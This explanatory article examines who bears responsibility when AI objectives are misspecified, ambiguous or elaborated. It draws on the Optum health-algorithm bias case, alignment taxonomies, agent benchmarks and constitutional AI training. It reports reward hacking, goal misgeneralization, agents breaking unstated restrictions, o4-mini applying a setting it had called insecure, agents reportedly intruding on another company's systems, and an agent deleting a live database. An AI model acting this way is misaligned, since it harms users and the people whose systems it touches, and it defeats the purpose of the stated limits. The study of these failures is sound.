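# Responsibility for misspecified, ambiguous and elaborated objectives in AI systems

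## What is a misspecified, ambiguous or elaborated objective?

An AI system's objective is whatever its builders or users have given it to aim at, such as a mathematical formula, a set of written principles or a one-line request. People often get objectives wrong or state them so loosely that more than one reading is reasonable. In the second case, either the designers have to supply the missing detail beforehand or the system has to supply it while it works. If harm follows, it matters what kind of fault the objective had and who could have prevented it. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, provides terms for these faults, while those for responsibility come from moral philosophy and law.

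### How an objective reaches a system

Most modern AI systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so the deepest layer of the objective is the formula that scores them during training. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting the numbers that make up a model until the score is as good as possible. When a system learns by acting and receiving a score for its actions, the formula is its reward function. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model or builds the system, controls this layer, though not always alone. When nobody can write a formula for a task, people compare the system's attempts and the system learns a reward from their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, from hundreds of human judgments about which of two videos looked more like one.

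Developers of language models also write principles. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, "developers" direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what both allow. OpenAI uses "developer" here to mean a business that builds an application on its model, not a company that makes the model. Such a business is usually a deployer, which is an organisation that uses the system for its own purpose. The user is the person who gives the system its immediate instructions.

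A deployer's share of the objective includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), the guardrails, the choice of audience and the choice of task, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026). One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT for the public.

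Some of these layers take priority over others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that instructions at the top, or "root", level can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest defaults. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now, at least formally, override it.

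### Three levels of objective, and what goes wrong between them

Suppose someone wants a robot to move a mug from one place to another, within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. Rudner and Toner use this example to distinguish three objectives. The *intended objective* (their "ideal specification") is the full wish. The *specified objective* (their "design specification") is what the designer builds in, perhaps an expression that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The *pursued objective* (their "revealed specification") is the one implied by the robot's behaviour. In Analytics India Magazine's summary, DeepMind's researchers call these three levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

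Observers infer the objective a system pursues from what it does, and the same actions may fit several objectives. There may also be more than one intended objective, because a developer, a deployer and a user can want different things from the same system.

*Misspecification* is a difference between the specified objective and the intended one. The mug formula is misspecified because it has no term for the mug's condition, so a robot that puts the mug in the right place on time but cracks it by slamming it down is not penalized. Amazon made a less visible mistake with a tool for rating job applicants. It trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, as a stand-in for strong candidates, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project took several months to discover this.

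Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as its designers intended. For example, a boat in a racing game looped around a harbour collecting points and never finished the race, because its reward formula rewarded looping. Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that fits the training but differs from the specified one in new situations, so the system departs from the formula as well as from what its designers intended.

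A specified objective is *ambiguous* when it allows more than one reasonable reading in the case at hand. For example, a person with two job offers, one better paid and one with more predictable hours, might ask a chatbot which is better. The request reflects what the person wants but doesn't say how to compare the offers. If the chatbot ranks them by pay and the person cared about hours, it has made an *interpretation error* by choosing a reasonable reading that the person did not intend. Written principles have the same weakness on a larger scale. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) conceded that its overarching goals were "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios where the goals might conflict".

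People or systems *elaborate* an objective when they add detail to it after someone has first stated it. In OpenAI's treatment of the job-offer case, as Infobae reports it, the system does the elaborating. The model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Designers elaborate in advance for many cases at once, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it added clarifications about conversations with teenagers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise from a year earlier, in which the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and adopted changes based on their disagreements.

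The work of settling an objective's details can shift between designers and the model. In October 2026 OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, leaving the model to work out details that designers used to fix beforehand. OpenAI argued that a reply should suit the individual user, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence of what suits them. A user or deployer may still explicitly ask for a slanted perspective, but the model must not infer that wish from what it thinks the person would like to hear.

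According to Zvi's summary, the revised Spec tells the model to handle an unclear request by covering every reading if it can, checking with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and otherwise asking or offering a safer alternative. Zvi complains that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in a difficult case. If that is right, OpenAI has elaborated its objective most in the cases that were already clear. The document is also partly an aspiration, since OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Researchers also dispute whether adding detail removes errors or moves them into another category.

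### The health-risk algorithm

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used such product and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Their article does not name the maker. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified it as Optum, and Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) named the product, Impact Pro, and Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group.

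Optum was the developer, and the health systems that used its scores to run their programmes were deployers. The closest equivalent to a chatbot user was the doctor who received a patient's score. Obermeyer's team worked with one deployer, a large academic hospital, and studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, and what Optum had trained it to predict. The full article explains the mechanism, and Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

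The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, costs, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the next year. The health system automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted risk as a candidate for its programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctor, gave the doctor background data and asked them to consider enrolling the patient.

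The scores forecast spending accurately but were a poor measure of need. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The scores missed this difference because Black patients received less care. They generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to factors such as transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending therefore has to understate illness among Black patients.

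The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Choosing a better target for the algorithm has a smaller effect. When the team trained its own predictors on the hospital's data, changing the target from total cost to the number of active chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. With avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays as the target, the share was 21.0%.

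In the terms above, the pursued objective closely matched the specified one, and the fault was that the specified objective differed from the intended one. The case also involves elaboration, because insurance databases have no column for "patients with the greatest health needs" and a designer had to turn the phrase into something a computer could predict. The designer chose cost, which made the objective usable but also made it wrong. The choice was defensible, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms.

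Optum repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

In public the company conceded less. Its parent told the Star Tribune that the researchers had found the cost model highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". If forecasting cost was the intended objective, Impact Pro had no misspecification, and the mistake belonged to hospitals that treated a cost forecast as a measure of need. This is hard to accept because Optum knew the score was meant to help select patients. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes the company describing the cost model as one of several inputs "intended to be used to select patients" for extra care.

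### Who was responsible, and in what sense

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate four senses of responsibility: causing an outcome, having a role or duty, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Causation is the widest. A party is a cause if its conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Optum's choice of target, the hospital's automatic threshold, the inequalities in earlier care and the algorithm itself were all causes in this sense. But Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks, never duties, liability or blame, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

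Optum's role was to build a sound tool, the hospital had a duty to its patients, and the doctors' role was to catch what the score missed. Optum relied on the doctors' role when it called the doctor's expertise the most important element in selection, but the evidence gives this argument little support. Of the patients the programme enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, again among those with similar scores, would have produced 26.9%. Patients below the 55th percentile did not reach a doctor by this route. Porter and colleagues argue that a role is fair only if its holder can practically perform it, and they warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest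 human absorbs the blame for failures further up.

On their account, a party deserves blame only if it was a cause of the result, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. Foresight is the hardest of these to settle here. Optum could say that the whole industry used cost. But researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same level of need, so a maker of health software had reason to check. The hospital had reason too, and it held the medical records that eventually exposed the problem. Once the study was out, neither could plead ignorance. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to others and accept the consequences. It has less demanding conditions than blame and can fall on an organisation that deserves no blame. It still matters when there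 is a responsibility gap, which is a harm that seems to call for someone to blame though nobody meets the conditions.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it need not follow blame either. On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the algorithm's results, "whether intentional or not", were unlawful in the state, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The regulators cited a rule that forbids insurers to rely on, produce or advance a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. A company could break that rule in good faith. The regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, but neither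 step would compensate the patients whom the programme had passed over. A patient who sued for negligence would have to prove that someone owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A difference between group averages does not prove this for any one person.

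## Does elaborating an objective remove errors or move them to another category?

Optum's revised target would have given higher scores to sick people whom the old one missed, so better detail removed errors in that case. In other cases, adding detail to an objective may change only what people call an error, or it may remove one error and create another. The difference matters in practice because most names for an error imply who is responsible. Calling it a wrong formula implies that the formula's author is responsible, and calling it a misreading implies that the company that built the system is, while calling it an "accident" may suggest that nobody is.

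### Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

Alignment researchers often divide the failures of trained systems into outer misalignment, where the reward was wrong, and inner misalignment, where the reward was right but the system learned a different goal. These are roughly the same as reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) gives a test for telling the two apart. Suppose a system is trained until it scores well, then moved to a new environment without further training, where it does something competent but unwanted. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one.

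To apply the test, someone has to say what reward the function gives in a situation its designers never planned for. Ngo concedes that when the new environment is very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the function to it. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every box it stacks. It trains in an empty building, then in a working warehouse it pushes a man out of its way to reach a shelf. It still earns the points, so the failure looks outer, because the designers forgot to penalise pushing people. The designers might answer that the formula was only meant to cover stacking, which it did well, and that the robot should have learned to stack boxes as any warehouse would want them stacked. On that view the robot generalised badly and the failure is inner. The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about how much an objective for stacking boxes is supposed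 to specify.

Suppose the designers elaborate the objective by adding a 100-point penalty for touching a person, then retrain the robot in the same empty building. Nobody is there to touch, so the penalty never applies and the robot learns exactly what it learned before. It pushes the next worker too. This shove earns a low score, so Ngo's test classifies the failure as inner rather than outer misalignment, although the robot's behavior hasn't changed. The designers can also now truthfully say that the objective penalized the shove.

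Ngo's second version of the distinction avoids this result by classifying failures by their cause. A failure is outer if a few easy corrections to the training examples would have prevented it, and inner if the system tends so strongly towards the bad behaviour that changing the rewards hardly helps. By this standard, the new penalty makes no difference until someone puts people, or dummies, in the training building. The classification is a matter of degree, because the rewards and the system's own tendencies both contribute to everything it does.

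Even this border moves as methods improve. Developers currently reward systems for their behaviour. If they learn to reward or penalise a system's internal activity as well, they will be able to prevent more failures with a better reward, so more failures will count as outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage, because outer failures are easier to see and so easier to fix. That is a fair defence of some relabelling, since when a failure once attributed to strange generalisation is attributed to a missing penalty instead, developers can identify something to correct and usually someone who could have corrected it. But the correction has to be made in training, and it wasn't in the empty warehouse example.

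### Categories that seem to assign blame

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, uses a broader scheme with four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the system causes without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

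The scheme sorts risks by remedy. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well for mistakes, whereas misalignment needs better oversight during training and safeguards that work even if the system is hostile. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and leave things out.

For Shah and colleagues, the difference between a mistake and misalignment depends largely on whether the system causes harm "knowingly". Their example of a mistake is a system that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. Suppose the operator then gives the system the maintenance records and a rule against loading such lines, and it overloads one anyway. The same outage is now probably misalignment. Shah and colleagues use "know" so broadly that it covers even a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, which makes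 it easy for an error to move from the first category to the second. Engineers would then look for a different remedy, but the added records and rule did not prevent the outage.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, doubts that categories such as misalignment, misuse and accident help much with particular scenarios. In Grace's example, Bob is considering an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his company thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This is misalignment, because the outcome satisfies the systems' strange values and nobody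 else's. It is also misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly, and perhaps an accident on the part of the makers and legislators who left the choice to him. Grace concludes that it may make no sense to trace an outcome to one party's values when it required the choices of several. A more detailed objective for Bob's system might change which label fits best, but Bob's decision would still be one of the causes.

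Krueger (2023) makes a moral objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, where "x-risk" means the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Krueger argues that "accident" absolves researchers, developers and deployers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who got what he wanted. Krueger thinks a catastrophe would more likely result from negligence by people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

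Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, added the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and said that "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blaming developers makes it look as if more careful developers would be the whole solution, when competition and other incentives push all developers towards less care. Krueger also said the main complaint was about treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with that point.

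The critics are right about the word "accident", since investigators of accidents routinely find fault. But Krueger also suggested in the same discussion that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications, which bears more directly on elaboration. If a developer's intention never covered a case, there is no settled answer to whether the result was "unintended", and the developer can later fill in the intention in whatever way is convenient. Optum's parent company came close to doing this when it said that its model was designed to predict cost.

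### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Some elaboration does change what a system does, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically how far it can help. In the model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, and their utility *U* increases whenever any of these features improves. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, where *s* is the state of the world and *C* also increases with every feature. Once all the resources are in use, one feature can improve only if another worsens. Each feature has a lowest possible value, or floor.

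The person gives the system an objective that includes only *J* of the *L* features, and the system maximizes it as far as it can. If this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included feature, and get a better score, so the process would not have converged.

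Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure. Overall utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level.

A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the effect of naming one more feature in the objective. The four features share 24 units, and the ideal is six units each, which scores 0. Every unit above six adds half a point, and every unit below six subtracts two points. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The system divides the units it can get equally among the features named in its objective.

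| Objective | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (starting state) | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | −12 |
| Names revenue and engagement; floors at 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −18 |
| Also names diversity; floors at 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −9 |
| Also names diversity; well-being can fall to −12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | −12 | −27 |
| Names all four | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Naming diversity in the objective halves the loss, from −18 to −9, and leaves the site better off than it was at the start. Diversity recovers from 0 to 8, so the improvement isn't just relabelling. Well-being, however, is at its floor whether or not diversity is named. If that floor were lower, at −12, which might stand for a community that drives its members to despair, the score would be −27 with diversity named and −36 without. Naming diversity improves the score by nine points in either case,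 but with the lower floor that isn't enough to prevent a disaster.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. The condition is that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of achievable states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. If the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is then either impossible or worse than that level. Suppose the condition holds and the system completely optimises a continuous objective that increases with each feature it names but omits at least one. Utility then ends at or below any chosen level, provided an omitted feature's floor is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is an incomplete objective that the system can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

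The website meets the condition because taking a unit from a feature already below six removes two points and adds only half a point elsewhere. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look at a feature's sensitivity, (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*), which is roughly the value of putting one more unit of resources into it. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as a feature grows and eventually shrinks to zero, if *U* and *C* are simple sums over the features, and if *C* never flattens out.

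So the theorem still applies when an objective names three features instead of two, as long as there is a fourth. But this doesn't make elaboration pointless, because the theorem covers the case where the system optimises to the limit, the features compete for the same resources and the floor is low enough. A system that stops early may do some good, as the website's would if it stopped when every feature had six units. An omitted feature that can't get very bad may not need to be named.

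Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned feature unchanged. On the website this would prevent all harm but also all improvement, because diversity and well-being would keep their 20 units and nothing would be left to share out. It is also hard in practice, since the system would have to protect many things that nobody has written down.

In the other remedy, a person revises the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the features that are most valuable at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. If the system can waste resources freely, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

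The remedies work best together. The person names only the most and the least sensitive feature, the system holds the other features fixed, and they repeat the process. Revenue and diversity would go from 2 and 10 to 6 and 6, then engagement and well-being would do the same, and the site would reach 0, the best possible score. (The formal guarantee assumes smoother functions than these, but the arithmetic gives the same result.) Each objective in the sequence names at most two features, yet the result is better than that of a single fixed objective that names three. If the model is a fair guide, an organisation that keeps checking and revising its objective can use a shorter one than an organisation that writes everything down at the outset and never revises it.

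### What agents do when detail is missing

In *AM-Bench* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested how missing detail affects AI agents. For each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or summarising access logs, they wrote a full version and six poorer ones in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that pass a model its instructions and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues graded every run against the full version, including any restrictions the agent had not seen.

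| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

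Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish but did little else wrong, and a user would notice that the work wasn't done. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, but every run that finished broke a restriction. A user who checked only whether the job was done wouldn't notice the violation. An unstated limit is more dangerous the more systems an agent can reach. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

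With no stated restriction (last row), 77.5% of runs finish the task and break the rules. In the terms used here, these are misspecifications, because the written task lacks something its author wanted. Adding an ambiguous restriction (second-to-last row) cuts the share to 38.6%, and many of the remaining failures are now interpretation errors. Stating the restriction in full (first row) cuts it to 0.5%. Partial elaboration therefore removes some errors and moves others to another category, while full elaboration removes nearly all of them. More than a fifth of runs still don't finish, for other reasons such as the five-minute time limit.

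Ambiguity also makes agents less consistent. With ambiguous constraints, an agent given the same task three times followed the restrictions at least once in 55.6% of cases, but all three times in only 36.7%. With full instructions, the figures were 99.6% and 97.2%.

The zero in the bottom row should be read with some caution. In one task an agent schedules a meeting, and the full version forbids it to open certain protected files. The version with "missing" constraints drops the ban but also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful", which describes those files. An agent that opened them was doing what it was told, so the fault lay in the instructions. At least in this task, then, the experiment measured the effect of inviting the agent to open the files as well as the effect of not forbidding it.

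Agents that asked for clarification got no reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents seldom ask about a limit when nothing suggests one exists, so a policy of "ask when unsure" helps least with the omissions that are hardest to notice.

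Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied requests for DevOps work (running and updating software in live use), such as deleting an old copy of some code or undoing a faulty release. They wrote 69 kinds of task in 32 wordings each, 2,208 prompts in all. The prompts varied in how clearly they named the action, how clearly they named the target, and how far a mistake would spread, while the right action and the computer environment stayed the same. Five combinations of agent and model worked on the prompts without human confirmation, and a program checked what they had changed.

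Vagueness about the target had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that achieved safe success, meaning the agent did the right thing and nothing more, fell from 67.9% with an exact target to 8.6% with the vaguest one. The share that touched the wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible consequences made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread to shared or live systems.

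These results show that naming the exact object is worthwhile, since it takes only a few extra words and prevents most wrong guesses. Even with an exact target, though, the agent did more than the task required in 31.4% of the runs where it acted. Some of these runs may have been defensible, because Ji and colleagues accept only one right action per task, but real cases can be severe. They cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test copy of the system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

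Whether an agent asks or guesses depends on the model and the program around it, as well as on the user's wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding program, but in only 10.5% inside a different one, OpenCode. The suppliers of the model and the program, which may be separate companies, can therefore each make the agent more likely to ask instead of guess.

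An earlier study, *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), tried adding general advice instead of specific detail. It tested nine models as agents that operate a desktop computer. Thirty of the 90 tasks were ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names, ran the wrong one without reading it, and deleted every file. Across the ambiguous tasks, the models formed an unwanted intention in 74.0% of cases on average and carried it out in 42.6%. The gap is partly due to small models that tried and failed. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked such behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

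Shayegani and colleagues then gave the agents a few sentences of advice, telling them either to consider safety and context or to stop and reflect before every step. In the better results over all 90 tasks, unwanted intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Yet some agents took in the advice and didn't follow it. One model, o4-mini, wrote that a file setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but applied the insecure setting anyway, so the files were no safer than without the advice. Without the advice, the same action might have passed for a mistake in DeepMind's sense, but it looks more like misalignment when the model has spelled out the danger before going ahead.

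### Rules that cover too much or too little

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares faulty AI objectives with the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law fills gaps in instructions with the authority those instructions reasonably implied, and it penalises agents who misbehave. Implied authority carries over to software fairly well, but penalties don't, because a program can't pay damages or go to prison.

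*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes legal rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. "Return goods within 30 days" is a rule, and "return goods within a reasonable time" is a standard. Designers who elaborate an objective in advance are writing rules. If they leave it broad, the system has to work with something like a standard and predict what people will later call reasonable, so an interpretation error is a sensible prediction that turned out to be wrong.

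A rule removes the need to predict, but it can give the wrong result. Under the 30-day limit, the shop turns away a customer whose parcel spent five weeks in the post and accepts a coat that someone has worn for four weeks. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive where it covers too much and underinclusive where it covers too little. The text is clear but differs from what the shop wanted, so these errors are misspecifications rather than misreadings, and the shop has exchanged one category of error for another.

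Elaborating an objective need not create one new error for each error it removes. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when the law supplies that detail. A rule can be detailed, for example "30 days from delivery, unworn", and a standard can be crude. A rule covers too much or too little largely because it is simple, and its author can make it more detailed. Doing so requires foreseeing cases, writing exceptions and getting everyone to apply them correctly. That work is easier to justify for a case that comes up every day than for one that may never come up.

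Precedent allows an objective to be elaborated gradually, as cases arise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that developers state their principles for AI models in general terms and that ordinary language makes it uncertain how such principles apply, a weakness that tests of written model principles also check for. It proposes borrowing from courts, which decide each new case to fit with earlier decisions. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the objective. In both approaches, people add detail after seeing what happened, so someone bears the consequences of the early cases.

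### A thousand support tickets

This example and its numbers are invented. An online shop (the deployer) uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 refund requests from its customers (the users). Another company (the developer) built the agent. Afterwards, the shop's managers review every request and say what decision they would have wanted.

The shop tries three objectives on the same tickets. The bare objective is "Settle refund requests fairly and quickly." The designer-elaborated objective adds a page of rules written by staff, including a refund for unopened goods within 30 days, no refund for opened goods, and a ban on revealing customers' addresses. The system-elaborated objective keeps the bare sentence, but the shop lets the agent work out the managers' habits from old tickets and ask when those tickets disagree.

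The managers sort the errors into interpretation errors, misspecifications and execution errors. An execution error is a failure to follow a clear instruction, such as misreading a date. The managers also note who could have prevented each error. The shop could have prevented misspecifications by writing better instructions, and the developer could have prevented execution errors by building a more reliable agent. Either could have prevented most interpretation errors, the shop by being clearer or the developer by training the agent to ask for clarification. In ten tickets, the customer left out a fact that the form requested.

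| | Bare | Designer-elaborated | System-elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category of error** | | | |
| Interpretation error | 120 | 10 | 80 |
| Misspecification | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Execution error | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| **Who could have prevented it** | | | |
| Shop only | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Developer only | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Shop or developer | 110 | 0 | 70 |
| Customer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total errors** | **200** | **100** | **120** |

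The page of rules halves the number of errors, from 200 under the bare objective to 100. It removes 135 of the original errors, leaves 45 with the same cause and moves 20 to another category. In those 20 tickets, the agent used to misread "fairly", and now it correctly follows a rule that the managers would have waived. The rules also create 35 errors in tickets that used to come out right. In 25 of these, the agent follows the ban on refunds for opened goods and refuses people whose goods arrived broken. In the other ten, it makes mistakes in following the longer instructions.

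When the agent supplies the detail itself, 95 of the original errors disappear, 90 remain and 15 move to another category. In those 15 cases, the agent now suspects an unwritten limit but guesses it wrongly. It also makes 15 new errors by treating a manager's old favour to one customer as the shop's policy.

The two methods also divide the remaining errors differently between the companies. Under the page of rules, no errors remain that each company could have prevented on its own. Either company could previously have prevented the errors in the 20 tickets that changed category, but now only the shop could have, because the agent followed the shop's instructions. The shop is responsible for far fewer errors, but it is solely responsible for most of them. When the agent fills in the detail, 70 errors remain that either company could have prevented, so each can blame the other.

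Counting errors gives a late refund the same weight as a leaked address, so the shop would also need to assess how bad each error was. It would need to track individual tickets too, because the total can hide changes. There are 60 misspecifications under both the bare objective and the page of rules, but the rules fixed 45 of the original 60, and 45 misspecifications affecting other customers replaced them.

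## Who decides what an ambiguous principle means when a model is trained?

In the shop example, the managers read all 1,000 tickets afterwards and said what they had wanted. A company that trains a large language model can't do the same, because training depends on far more judgments than its staff could check. Human annotators and other AI models make most of these judgments, and their interpretation of a vague phrase becomes part of what the model learns.

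### From a written principle to a trained model

In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a training method called constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. The developer takes a model that follows almost any instruction and collects its replies to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each reply against one principle, and the model rewrites the reply in response. They repeat this for several rounds, choosing a principle at random each time. The developer then trains a new model on the rewritten replies and some ordinary helpful ones.

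In the second phase, the new model writes two replies to each request, and a judge model picks the one that better follows another randomly drawn principle. The developer then trains the model to produce replies like the ones the judge picked. In an older version that is still common, human annotators compare the replies, usually with few instructions.

Two judges can both follow the principle "minimize harm" and still choose different replies when a user asks for an honest opinion of a weak first novel. A judge that counts hurt feelings as harm will pick the gentler reply, while one that counts only physical injury may pick the blunter one. He et al. add that the method doesn't separately check whether a principle applies to the conversation.

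A reading can enter at any of these steps:

| Step | What has to be settled | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Which principles to include, and how loosely to word them | The developer's staff, sometimes with public input |
| Drawing a principle | Which principle counts this time | Chance, in a procedure the developer designed |
| Criticising and rewriting | What the principle requires of this reply | A copy of the model |
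| Comparing two replies | Which reply follows the principle better | A judge model or a human annotator |
| Learning a reward | How past comparisons extend to new replies | A second model, trained on the comparisons |
| Answering users | What the principle means in a new case | The finished model |

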